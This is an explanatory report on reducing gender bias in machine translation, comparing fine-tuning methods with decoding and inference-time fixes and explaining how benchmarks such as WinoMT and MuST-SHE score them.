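# Reducing gender bias in machine translation: retraining the model compared with changing how it decodes

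## How translation systems get gender wrong, and how the fixes are measured

Gender bias is among the best-documented faults of machine translation. Systems mistranslate women as men much more often than men as women, and they assign some occupations one gender even when the source sentence indicates the other. These errors are most visible when the target language has to mark a person's gender and the source language does not, as in translation from English into Spanish, Italian, French or German.

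*A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers, the earliest from 2016. Of these, 51 propose a remedy, and none of the remedies is clearly the best. Broadly, a developer can retrain the translation model, which usually takes specially prepared data, or keep the model as it is and change how it generates or selects translations. The two approaches are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different kinds of gender error and scored them with different measures.

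### Where the gender comes from

Languages with grammatical gender sort nouns into classes such as masculine and feminine, and other words have to agree with them. In Italian, these include articles, adjectives and many participles. English has almost none of this agreement. It marks gender in "he" and "she", in words like "mother", and in a few pairs like "actor" and "actress". To say "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" in Italian, a woman says "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" and a man says "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". The English sentence doesn't show whether to use -a or -o, so a translator has to get the speaker's gender from somewhere else.

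*Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) uses the Mumbai sentence, which comes from a TED talk, to illustrate words whose gender depends only on who is speaking. This report calls them speaker-dependent words. A text translator receives the same English text whoever wrote it. A system that works from audio can use the pitch of the speaker's voice, but pitch is an unreliable guide to gender for children, some transgender people and people with vocal impairments. Someone who knows the speaker can supply the speaker's gender.

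Other sentences state the gender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the pronoun "her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation has "la doctora". *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) shows a system output with "el doctor" and "la enfermera", a male doctor and a female nurse. This is a mistranslation, because the system followed the stereotype even though the source sentence gives the doctor's gender.

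Other sentences, such as "The doctor had been busy", don't indicate the person's gender. Spanish convention would usually make the doctor masculine, but the feminine is equally faithful, and some speakers avoid the choice by using newer forms ending in -e. Since none of these translations is wrong on its own, bias only becomes visible over many sentences, when one gender keeps turning up. A fix can also overcorrect, replacing one default with another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) includes an ambiguous sentence for which a debiased English–Ukrainian model made the noun feminine in every output.

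### How a system produces a translation

A translation model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder first converts the source tokens into lists of numbers, one list per token. Each list also reflects the surrounding words, so the numbers for "doctor" can carry a trace of a later "her". The decoder then builds the translation from left to right. At every step it combines the encoder's numbers with the target tokens produced so far and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The system adds one token, and the step repeats until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole translation y of a source sentence x is the product of the steps:

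p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

A decoder-only model, the design behind most large language models, has no separate encoder. It receives the instruction and the source sentence as the beginning of a text and continues that text one token at a time. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) gave some of their models an instruction to translate from English into Italian, then the English sentence after the label "English:", then the label "Italian:" with nothing after it. They treated the model's continuation as the translation. Dedicated translation models train on huge numbers of sentence pairs, while large language models train mostly on text in single languages and learn to translate incidentally or through later instruction training.

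Training adjusts the weights so that the next token in the training text becomes more probable. If that text mentions men more often than women, the model assigns higher probabilities to masculine forms when the source contains few clues about gender. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) counted gendered English words such as "he" and "woman" in their training data. They found 2.4 masculine sentences for every feminine one in 17.5 million English–German sentence pairs. In a much smaller English–Hebrew set, drawn from TED talks, the ratio was 1.8.

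Nearly balanced data can still produce a biased model, though. Their English–Spanish data, from United Nations documents, had a ratio of only 1.1, yet the resulting model translated people as men more than six times as often as women on a test with equal numbers of each. The feminine sentences came largely from phrases like "violence against women", which taught the model little about female engineers.

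One wrong gender choice can also lead to others, because each token depends on the ones before it. Saunders and Byrne's German model translated "the developer" in "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty" as the masculine "den Entwickler", and then translated "she" as "er" ("he").

Translation systems usually turn the probabilities into a single sentence with beam search. It keeps a handful of partial translations, say four, extends each with likely next tokens, scores all the extensions and again keeps the best four. It then returns the most probable complete translation it has found. Greedy decoding is beam search that keeps only one partial translation at each step.

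Searching for the most probable translation amplifies any gender bias the model already has. Suppose a model gives the masculine version of a sentence a probability of 70% and the feminine version 30%. Sampling from those probabilities would produce the feminine version about 30% of the time, but search would never produce it.

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured the effect in translation from German into English. With random sampling, the system recovered 35% of the instances of "she" in the human translations and 33% of those of "her"; with beam search it recovered 4% and 2%. To hold overall quality equal, they compared a fully trained sampling model with a beam-search model trained for only a third of one pass over the data, and so little training may itself have reduced recovery of the rarer feminine pronouns. Their fully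 trained models show the same pattern, although from English into German they lean feminine, because the German "sie" means "she", "they" and formal "you" and is therefore the more frequent pronoun. Search therefore favours frequent forms, which are usually masculine.

Sampling is not a remedy, since it lowered the fully trained model's score on BLEU, the standard quality measure explained below, by 14 points. But the result matters for comparing the methods because, if part of the bias arises in decoding, the model's alternatives may already include a feminine translation that a developer could retrieve without retraining.

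### Changing the weights or leaving them alone

Methods that change the translation model's weights are training-time mitigation. These include training a new model from scratch on rebalanced data and fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Methods that leave the weights unchanged are inference-time mitigation, and they may alter the input, the decoding, or the choice among finished outputs.

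An inference-time method can be as simple as changing the input sentence. In an early demonstration, Stanovsky and colleagues put the word "pretty" before every female person in their English test sentences and "handsome" before every male one, then sent the sentences to Google Translate. The share of people translated with the correct gender rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. Stanovsky and colleagues called the method impractical because it requires knowing beforehand who is a woman, but it shows that an unchanged system can produce feminine forms that it normally doesn't.

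In their review, Savoldi and colleagues counted ten papers with dedicated training, nine with fine-tuning, seven with inference-time approaches and ten with a rewriter, a separate program that converts a finished translation into another gender or into neutral wording. A rewriter doesn't change the translation model's weights, so it belongs with the inference-time approaches, even if it had to be trained itself. Michal Měchura, in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)* (2026), lists Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple among the vendors that offer rewriting.

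Some methods combine retraining with changes to decoding. Saunders and Byrne took a finished translation, generated every version of it with differently gendered word forms, and used a second model, which they had fine-tuned, to choose the best one. They applied this to the output of four commercial systems whose weights they could not access. This leaves the original system unchanged but requires a second, retrained model, so it has some of the drawbacks of both approaches.

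Several training methods also require an extra step at translation time. For example, if a model is trained to use a tag for the speaker's gender, someone has to supply that tag with each new input.

### What "labelled data" can mean

The usual case against training-time methods is that they need labelled data. The phrase covers at least four things, with very different price tags.

Speaker-gender labels attach one gender to a whole recording or talk. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) labelled 2,294 TED talks, 1,569 by men and 725 by women, using the pronouns in the biography on each speaker's page. They avoided detecting gender automatically from the voice because that would have added errors to the training data. A speaker label helps a system translate "I was born", but not choose the gender of a doctor or nurse whom the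 speaker mentions.

Gender tags on source words are more detailed but take longer to make. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) sets out rules for tagging each English noun or pronoun that refers to a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, with a number to distinguish different people in a sentence. A trained linguist tagged the corpus by hand, sentence by sentence.

Gender-balanced parallel sentences come in pairs, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work", with a translation for each sentence. One sentence is about a man and the other is about a woman. To make them, someone writes a template, fills it in with professions from a list and checks the translations, rather than annotating an existing corpus.

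Rescigno and colleagues suggest that their annotations could supply preference pairs for Direct Preference Optimisation, a common way of training language models on comparisons. Each pair consists of two translations of the same source, with the better one marked. Training raises the probability of the preferred translation relative to the rejected one.

All four concern preparation. A method can do without them and still need to be told the speaker's gender when it translates, and Savoldi and colleagues' review describes the inference-time methods as suited to exactly that situation. A method that needs no labelled data may therefore still need gender information.

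### BLEU and WinoMT

BLEU, the traditional measure of translation quality, compares a system's output with a human reference. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, and B is a penalty that drops below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. Scores run from 0 to 100. BLEU can show whether a gender fix has damaged translation in general, but gender errors barely change the score, since a wrong ending affects only one word among many.

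WinoMT fills that gap for sentences that state the gender. Stanovsky and colleagues assembled it in 2019 from two English test sets about pronoun reference. It has 3,888 sentences of the doctor-and-nurse type, almost equally divided between men and women apart from 240 with a neutral pronoun. It needs no human translations. The scoring goes as follows:

1. The system under test translates every sentence.
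2. An alignment program finds the target word that corresponds to the person in question, linking "the doctor" to "el doctor".
3. A grammatical analyser reads off the gender of that word.
4. The script compares it with the gender of the English pronoun.

WinoMT accuracy is the percentage of people in the test sentences whose gender is translated correctly. The automatic scoring introduces some noise, because some words don't show gender. For example, the Italian and French article "l'" is the same for both genders, and Hebrew spells the male and female "baker" alike. Native speakers checked a sample of 100 outputs for each system and language. Their annotations matched the automatic scoring 87% of the time on average, compared with 90% agreement among themselves.

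Accuracy alone doesn't show which groups the errors affect, so WinoMT users also report two differences. The first, ΔG, is the F1 score on masculine people minus the F1 score on feminine people. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For feminine people, precision is the share of words the system made feminine that should be feminine, and recall is the share of words that should be feminine which the system got right. The second difference, ΔS, is accuracy on sentences with stereotypical roles, such as male doctors and female nurses, minus accuracy on sentences with the roles reversed. US labour statistics determine which roles count as stereotypical. Stanovsky and colleagues computed ΔS from F1 scores, but this report uses Saunders and Byrne's definition, which is based on accuracy, unless noted otherwise. The ideal value for both differences is zero, and a large negative value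 is as bad as a large positive one.

ΔG and ΔS measure different faults. In the 2019 tests, Microsoft Translator had a ΔG of exactly 0 in German, so it did equally well on men and women overall. Its ΔS, on the F1 definition, was 30.2, because it did well on people in jobs expected of their gender and badly on the rest.

Saunders and Byrne warn that a low ΔS can also mislead. Suppose a system that makes everyone masculine is tested on 100 men and 100 women, with each group split equally between stereotypical and reversed roles. It would score 50% on both kinds of sentence, so ΔS would be 0 and the system would look free of stereotypes. But its F1 would be 67 for men and 0 for women, giving a ΔG of 67. Their own Spanish model, with its six men for every woman, had a ΔS of 2.0 and a ΔG of 36.7.

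A system can get a person's gender right by luck. If it always makes librarians feminine, it gets every female librarian right without using the pronoun. Manna and colleagues therefore also report minimal pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only when the system gets both the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence right. For mBART, an encoder-decoder model, ordinary WinoMT accuracy into Italian was 60.9% and minimal pair accuracy was 38.5%.

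WinoMT has limits that Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledged from the start. The sentences are artificial, the set is small enough to overfit, and the score covers only one person per sentence. Fine-tuning on short sentences about professions also trains the model on data similar to the test set.

### MuST-SHE, and why two numbers need multiplying

MuST-SHE uses natural speech from TED talks. Bentivogli and colleagues selected 1,062 segments for English–Italian and 1,074 for English–French, and later added Spanish. Each segment has the audio, the English transcript and a human translation in which annotators marked every word that must agree with a person's gender, about 2,000 per language. The set separates segments where only the speaker's identity determines the gender from those where the content does, so researchers can score each group separately.

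Every reference translation also has a deliberately wrong twin, identical except that the marked words have the opposite gender. Bentivogli and colleagues computed BLEU against the right and the wrong version and looked at the gap. Gaido and colleagues replaced this with something more direct. Say the reference has "stata", the feminine form of "been". A system may produce "stato", which is the right word in the wrong gender, or it may produce another verb altogether, which is no evidence about gender either way. They separated the cases:

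- **Term coverage** is the share of marked words that the system produces at all, in either gender.
- **Gender accuracy** is the share of those produced words that have the correct gender.

Multiplying coverage by accuracy gives the share of gender-marked words that the system produces in the correct form, because the number of produced words cancels out. Suppose a set of references contains 100 feminine words. System A produces 60 of them in either gender, 30 of them feminine, so its coverage is 60% and its accuracy is 50%. System B produces 45, 27 of them feminine, so its coverage is 45% and its accuracy is 60%. B's accuracy is ten points higher, but it produces three fewer feminine words. A method that alters decoding could easily turn A into B by steering the system away from difficult words.

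The product of coverage and accuracy can be low in real systems. Gaido and colleagues tested a text translation model on the speaker-dependent part of the English–Italian set. It covered 66.25% of the feminine words and got 16.23% of those right, so it translated fewer than 11 feminine words in 100 correctly. Their baseline speech system, which had access to the speaker's voice, covered fewer of the words (58.75%) but got a larger share of those right (33.62%), so it translated nearly 20 in 100 correctly.

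The product is a lower bound, because an uncovered word is not always mistranslated. Gaido and colleagues read a sample of outputs and found that only about a third of the uncovered cases were bad translations. The rest were fluent and faithful, and used either a synonym, which was sometimes correctly feminine, or a construction that needs no gender.

Accuracy scores on WinoMT and MuST-SHE are also hard to compare because the two benchmarks handle translations with no detectable gender differently. WinoMT counts them as errors, while MuST-SHE excludes them from gender accuracy and reflects them only in coverage. Neither accuracy score is very informative for source sentences that don't indicate gender, so researchers compare how often each gendered form appears in the translations of those sentences.

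### Masculine defaults in 2026

Basque has no grammatical gender and even its personal pronouns are neutral, so a Basque sentence about a cashier usually doesn't indicate the cashier's gender. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences and had 15 systems, including Google Translate, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, translate them into Spanish. Most of the systems also translated them into French. When they compared the genders in the output with employment figures for the Basque Country, the results were still lopsided.

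All the systems favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the region, but the Spanish score for that occupation across all the systems implies masculine forms roughly 85% of the time. The systems do follow the labour market to some degree. GPT-5 was the closest match in Spanish, with a correlation of 0.49 between feminine forms and women's actual share of each job. Spanish and French use the masculine when gender is unknown, which explains part of the masculine surplus. It cannot explain all of it, because several systems used mostly feminine forms for nurses, and the grammar is the same for nurses as for housekeepers. The two named language models date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

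Rescigno and colleagues found the same bias toward the masculine in translation from English into Italian. They compared mBART with TowerInstruct, a large language model tuned for translation, on sentences derived from MuST-SHE. When the English was ambiguous but the Italian translation was gendered, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, compared with 221 and 29 for mBART. TowerInstruct's newer design helped little, which fits with Manna and colleagues' finding that decoder-only models do not generally handle gender better than encoder-decoder models.

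The two models differed more where the English stated the gender. Among clearly feminine mentions that the annotators could match to a gendered Italian word, mBART used the masculine for 25 of 113 and TowerInstruct for 8 of 112. The opposite error, using the feminine for a man, occurred twice with mBART and never with TowerInstruct.

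## Fine-tuning on 388 hand-written sentences

Fine-tuning can remove many of these errors with very little data. In 2020 Saunders and Byrne wrote a single English template, "The [profession] finished [his/her] work", and filled it with 194 professions and both pronouns to make 388 sentences. They took the professions from a list based on US labour statistics, merging specialities such as "industrial engineer" and "locomotive engineer" into "engineer". They machine-translated the sentences into German, Spanish and Hebrew and checked the results by hand. Fine-tuning on this set took minutes on one GPU.

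Saunders and Byrne borrowed the idea from domain adaptation, in which developers continue training a general model on, say, medical texts so that it translates medicine better. They treated text free of gender bias as another domain, and expected a few hundred trusted sentences to work better than trying to rebalance millions. A survey, *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), identifies two domains that matter here, the sentences that the bias affects and the sentences without gendered terms, whose translation should not get worse.

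### Swapping genders in existing data

The obvious alternative is to rebalance real data by adding counterfactual copies of training sentences, with the genders swapped, so that men and women appear in the same contexts equally often. Swapping is easy in English, where it mostly means exchanging words like "he" and "she". It is much harder in the translation, where every word that agrees with the person in gender has to change and the rest must stay the same.

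Saunders and Byrne got around this by retranslating. About 12% of their English–German sentence pairs contain a gendered English word. They swapped the gender of these words in the English and had the baseline model translate the new sentences. Then they fine-tuned the baseline on the originals and the swapped copies together, which took several hours. BLEU barely changed. Accuracy on WinoMT rose from 60.1% to 64.0% for German and from 49.6% to 52.8% for Spanish, but fell from 51.3% to 48.3% for Hebrew.

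Two control experiments help explain the small gains. When Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned on the original gendered sentences without swapping anything, accuracy reached 53.0% in Spanish and 53.6% in Hebrew. Both figures are higher than with the balanced set, so in those languages the swapped copies added no benefit beyond that of fine-tuning on sentences about people. They also kept the original English but replaced the human translations with the baseline's own. ΔG, the gap between the scores for men and women, then widened from 18.6 to 20.0 in German and from 15.1 to 23.0 in Hebrew, although it narrowed in Spanish.

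Saunders and Byrne suspect that retranslation amplifies the baseline's bias. If the swapped English sentence is about a female engineer and the baseline uses the masculine form, fine-tuning on the new sentence pair reinforces the error it should correct. At Microsoft, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary also tried retranslating swapped sentences (*Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, 2023). They found the results inferior and gave the same explanation.

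### More accuracy, lower BLEU

Fine-tuning on the hand-written sentences changed the models far more, as these results from Saunders and Byrne show. Accuracy is the percentage score on WinoMT, and BLEU is measured on general test sets, which are TED talks for Hebrew and news for the other languages.

| Fine-tuning | German BLEU | German accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Hebrew BLEU | Hebrew accuracy |
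|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 42.7 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| Balanced counterfactual data | 42.5 | 64.0 | 27.7 | 52.8 | 23.8 | 48.3 |
| Hand-written, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 68.6 | 22.9 | 65.7 |
| Hand-written, to convergence | 36.5 | 85.3 | 25.3 | 72.4 | 22.5 | 72.6 |
| Hand-written, no WinoMT professions | 40.6 | 71.2 | 26.5 | 64.1 | 23.1 | 56.5 |
| Hand-written, with weight penalty | 42.2 | 74.2 | 27.2 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 65.2 |

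"Stopped early" means that Saunders and Byrne ended training once BLEU on a separate validation set had dropped by 5%. In German, this raised accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered BLEU by 1.9. When they continued training until the model had almost fully fitted the 388 sentences, accuracy rose by another 7.0 points and BLEU fell by another 4.3, a much larger loss for each point of accuracy gained. At convergence, Spanish had lost 2.5 BLEU and Hebrew 1.3, both less than German, and each had gained more than 20 points of accuracy.

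The early-stopped models also treated men and women more evenly. ΔG went from 18.6 to −0.7 in German, from 36.7 to 5.2 in Spanish and from 15.1 to −3.3 in Hebrew. The effect on stereotyping was less consistent. ΔS halved in German, to 6.5, and remained high in Hebrew, at 20.2. In Spanish it moved from 2.0 to −8.7, so the fine-tuned model did better on people in roles that defy the stereotype. That is further from zero, but the baseline was close to zero only because it translated almost everyone as masculine.

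Since the training set resembles WinoMT, a model could improve its score just by learning the vocabulary being tested, such as the German for a female carpenter. To test this, Saunders and Byrne removed every profession that occurs in WinoMT, which left 216 sentences, and added sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work" to bring the total back to 388. Around three-fifths of the accuracy gain remained in German, three-quarters in Spanish and a little over a third in Hebrew. Vocabulary therefore explains only part of the improvement, and possibly less than these fractions suggest, because the new set also contains fewer professions overall, 108 instead of 194.

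Even so, the model may not have learned to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 388 sentences don't require this, because none of them mentions two people. Naik and colleagues reran the experiment with new models and looked at the French translations of "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car". Their baseline made both people masculine, while a model fine-tuned on the hand-written sentences plus some ordinary ones made both feminine. WinoMT counts the second translation as a success because it checks only the driver's gender. Naik and colleagues often saw this pattern in French, Spanish and Italian, and suspect that the models apply the gender of whatever pronoun is present.

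### Catastrophic forgetting and Elastic Weight Consolidation

The falling BLEU scores are a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of general ability when a model is fine-tuned on narrow data. A translation model uses the same weights for news, speeches and sentences about professions. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights only to fit the 388 sentences, which all have the same structure and nearly the same length. Nothing in the process measures whether an adjustment worsens the translation of a long news sentence. The counterfactual sets did little damage, probably because they resemble the original training data.

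Saunders and Byrne limited the forgetting with Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a method from earlier research on neural networks. It adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ × Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

L(θ) is the ordinary loss, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the correct translations of the hand-written sentences. The sum runs over all the weights. For each weight j, θⱼᴮ is its value in the original, biased model and θⱼ is its current value, so the squared difference grows as the weight moves away from its original value. Fⱼ is an estimate of the Fisher information, which is high if a small change to the weight would make the model much worse at its original training text. λ sets the strength of the penalty. EWC is plain fine-tuning when λ is zero, and the weights hardly move when it is very high.

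Suppose two weights both move by 0.1, and F is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. The penalties are 0.1 × λ and 0.001 × λ. The penalty is a hundred times larger for the more important weight, so training mostly changes weights that matter less for general translation.

With EWC, the German model scored 42.2 BLEU and 74.2% accuracy. Compared with the early-stopped model, it regained 1.4 of the 1.9 lost BLEU points but lost 4.1 points of accuracy. The trade-off was better in Spanish and Hebrew, where EWC recovered nearly half of the lost BLEU and accuracy fell by less than one point. However, Saunders and Byrne do not report results for a model trained without the EWC penalty and stopped at the same BLEU, so some of EWC's benefit may come from changing the model less.

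Unlike plain fine-tuning, EWC also needs samples of the original training text to estimate F. Saunders and Byrne's other remedy was to use the fine-tuned model only to choose between gendered variants of the original model's output.

### Adding ordinary sentences

Later experiments show that most of the BLEU loss is avoidable, often by simpler means than EWC. Naik and colleagues added a few hundred randomly chosen sentence pairs from the original training data to the 388 hand-written ones. Their models were trained on between 35 and 135 million pairs, many more than Saunders and Byrne's.

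In Spanish, the hand-written sentences alone raised WinoMT accuracy from 55.8% to 76.8% and lowered BLEU on a 2013 news test from 35.5 to 34.9. Adding 200 random pairs returned BLEU to 35.5 and kept accuracy at 75.9%. Results for Italian were similar. The trade-off was worse in French, where the hand-written set raised accuracy from 53.5% to 78.2% but lowered BLEU by about one point on average over four test sets. Adding the random pairs recovered roughly two-thirds of that point but reduced accuracy to 72.2%.

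Naik and colleagues also built better counterfactual data, this time by editing the translations directly. They began with real training pairs of at most 20 words whose English side had exactly one gendered pronoun and one profession. They swapped the English pronoun and used a statistical model to mark the words in the translation that had to agree with the person. Dictionaries and an inflection program supplied the new forms. For example, "Le soldat allemand est très content" became "La soldate allemande est très contente". They took at most ten examples per profession, which left 413 pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian.

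This set is far smaller than Saunders and Byrne's counterfactual data, but it worked far better. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 57.3% in Italian, and reached 77.2% in Spanish and 70.6% in French. The Spanish and Italian results are slightly higher than those of the hand-written set. BLEU stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline on every test. Combining the edited, hand-written and random sentences raised accuracy by 23.0 points in Spanish, 21.6 in French and 19.0 in Italian, and lowered BLEU by at most 0.4. The method needs few sentences, but it also needs the original training corpus and grammatical software for the target language.

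The edited data also taught the French model a new mistake, translating "she" as "il" ("he"). In one training pair, the English "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing" had become "she pays nothing". The French translation correctly had "la cliente" in place of "le client", but still had "il". Since "he" was about three times as common as "she" in the sampled sentences, swapping genders created many pairs like this and few that matched "he" with "elle". WinoMT doesn't detect the error if the profession has the right gender. Naik and colleagues did not see it in Spanish or Italian, probably because those languages often leave out subject pronouns.

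### Real biographies and more varied templates

One might expect tens of thousands of real sentences to work better than a few hundred artificial ones. In *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020) extracted English–Spanish sentence pairs from Wikipedia biographies and discarded enough of those about men to leave 27,000 pairs for each gender. They then fine-tuned a model trained on European Parliament text, using these pairs alone or mixed with varying amounts of the original data.

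BLEU rose from 26.9 for the original model to as much as 28.8. Much of this gain came from having more data, since a model trained from the start on both datasets scored 28.4. WinoMT accuracy hardly improved, from 47.3% for the model trained on both datasets to 49.8% for the best fine-tuned one. Accuracy on stereotypical roles rose by ten points, to 66.3%, but on reversed roles the best fine-tuned models were no more than a point ahead of the original parliamentary model. As with Saunders and Byrne's United Nations data, an overall balance of men and women was not enough, probably because real biographies contain the same skewed professions as other text. Costa-jussà and de Jorge propose swapping genders as the next step.

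A direct comparison of templates and biographies suggests the same. In *Gender Bias Mitigation for NMT Involving Genderless Languages*, Corral and Saralegi (2022) studied translation from Basque into Spanish. In Basque, the clue to a person's gender is usually a name or a noun like "mother". The test included sentences like "Mikelek erizain izan nahi du" ("Mikel wants to be a nurse"), where the Spanish should use the masculine "enfermero".

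Corral and Saralegi wrote 33 templates with one person and 13 with two, and set some of each aside for testing. They filled the rest with 83 occupations and just over 200 names and gendered nouns. The one-person templates alone produced more than 770,000 training examples. To prevent forgetting, they mixed in ordinary sentence pairs at a ratio of ten to one. In the most successful version, they also tagged every Basque word with 1 for a male person, 2 for a female person or 0 for anything else. The tags come from a list of names and nouns, both in training and when translating new text, and a developer can extend the list without retraining.

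On the held-out one-person templates, the baseline translated occupations correctly, with the right gender, for 59% of men and 14% of women. Fine-tuning with templates and tags raised these figures to 99% and 97%. BLEU fell by 0.1 on each of three general test sets (news, classic books and TED talks). Fine-tuning without tags on about 84,000 sentences from Wikipedia biographies raised the figure for women to only 20%.

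A model trained only on one-person templates, without tags, gave the opposite gender to 24% of the men and 17% of the women in sentences with two people. It tended to apply one gender to both people, much like the French models that made both the hairdresser and the driver feminine. Adding two-person templates and tags to the training data eliminated these errors on the test. The test used new templates but names and occupations from the training data, so this perfect score is a best case.

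The number of templates mattered more than their complexity. Ten short templates of each type worked nearly as well as the full collection. With the amount of data fixed at 32,200 examples, Corral and Saralegi cut the share of wrongly gendered occupations on the one-person test from 7.7% to 1.7% by using ten templates of each type instead of one. Saunders and Byrne's single template therefore probably provided too little variety, even though it was enough to greatly improve WinoMT scores.

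### Changing what training rewards

*Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2023) changes the training objective instead of using hand-written sentences. It starts from the idea that the encoder's numbers for a word like "doctor" carry too little information about the gender given elsewhere in the sentence. The researchers searched five-year-old English–German training data with a list of gendered words, which required no hand labelling, and kept sentences that mention only men or only women. After discarding surplus masculine sentences, they had 172,862 pairs.

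Their method, contrastive learning, compares sentences with each other during training. It averages the encoder's output for an English sentence into one list of numbers, h, and adds this loss:

L_GC = −Σ log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h, h*)/τ) ]

Here h⁺ stands for each sentence of the same gender in the current training batch, and h* for each sentence of either gender. The function sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is low when sentences about one gender resemble each other more than they resemble sentences about the other, which requires the encoder to represent gender clearly.

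The full training loss has three parts:

L = (1 − α) × L_MT + α × L_KD + λ × L_GC

L_MT is the ordinary translation loss. L_KD, the distillation loss, is low when the model's predictions match those of a frozen copy of the original model. Like EWC, it helps prevent forgetting, but it constrains the model's predictions rather than its weights. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.4 and λ to 1.

They tested the method on SMaLL-100, a model that translates between about a hundred languages. After 700 training steps, German accuracy on WinoMT rose from 57.4% to 84.7%, while spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that counts word pieces, stayed at 36.0. Most of the improvement came from the new loss. Averaged over ten target languages, accuracy was 46.2% for the original model, 52.0% after fine-tuning on the same balanced data with only the translation loss, and 67.4% with all three losses.

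The improvement also spread to languages not used in the fine-tuning. Accuracy was on average only 3.6 points lower after training on English–Turkish pairs than on English–German ones, even though Turkish has no grammatical gender. This supports the idea that the missing information belongs in the encoder.

The method lowered translation quality in some cases. Two larger models, M2M-100 and NLLB-200, lost 0.6 and 0.5 spBLEU. When Lee and colleagues tested SMaLL-100 on translation among 20 languages other than English, its average score fell from 16.1 to 15.8, a drop that testing only the fine-tuned language pair would not have shown.

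Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, took what looks like the opposite approach and trained a model to hide gender. They fine-tuned T5, a general-purpose language model, on 100,000 sentence pairs with gendered pronouns, and masked those pronouns in the English. A second network, the adversary, tried to predict gender from the encoder's output. Each training step changed the translation model's weights in the direction opposite to

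∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

where L_P is the translation loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ denotes the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The first term makes translation better. The second removes any part of that change that would affect the adversary's success, and the third makes the adversary worse. With the pronouns masked, the only gender the encoder could reveal was a guess from the rest of the sentence, such as the profession. Discouraging such guesses should leave more of the decision to the pronoun once it is visible again, so the approach is compatible with Lee and colleagues' after all.

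Fleisig and Fellbaum defined gender for the adversary in two ways, using either pronouns or the model's own representations of words like "he" and "she". Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 62.9% and 64.9% in French, and from 53.7% to 78.9% and 72.7% in German. BLEU rose by 1.5 to 3.1 points in three of the four cases and fell from 30.7 to 29.2 in the fourth. These differences are weak evidence about the method because some models trained longer than others. The model whose BLEU fell made one pass over the data, while its baseline made two. Each model took 24 to 72 hours to train on one GPU.

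Keeping most of the weights fixed should also limit forgetting. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, fine-tuned only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output. They used sentences of the form "He is the [profession]" and "She is the [profession]", with translations from native speakers. Training took about ten minutes.

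Eluz and colleagues measured BLEU losses of 0.1 in German, 0.2 in Hebrew and 0.8 in Spanish. Accuracy also rose only slightly, from 62.2% to 67.1% in German, from 56.3% to 58.9% in Spanish and from 52.1% to 54.0% in Hebrew, even though the training sentences used WinoMT's own professions. Stereotyping, measured with F1 scores, got worse in two of the three languages, with ΔS rising from 12.5 to 21.5 in German and from 16.7 to 20.0 in Spanish. The model may still have relied on stereotypes because new embeddings can make feminine words more likely in general but don't change the layers that connect a profession to its pronoun.

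### From test sentences to natural ones

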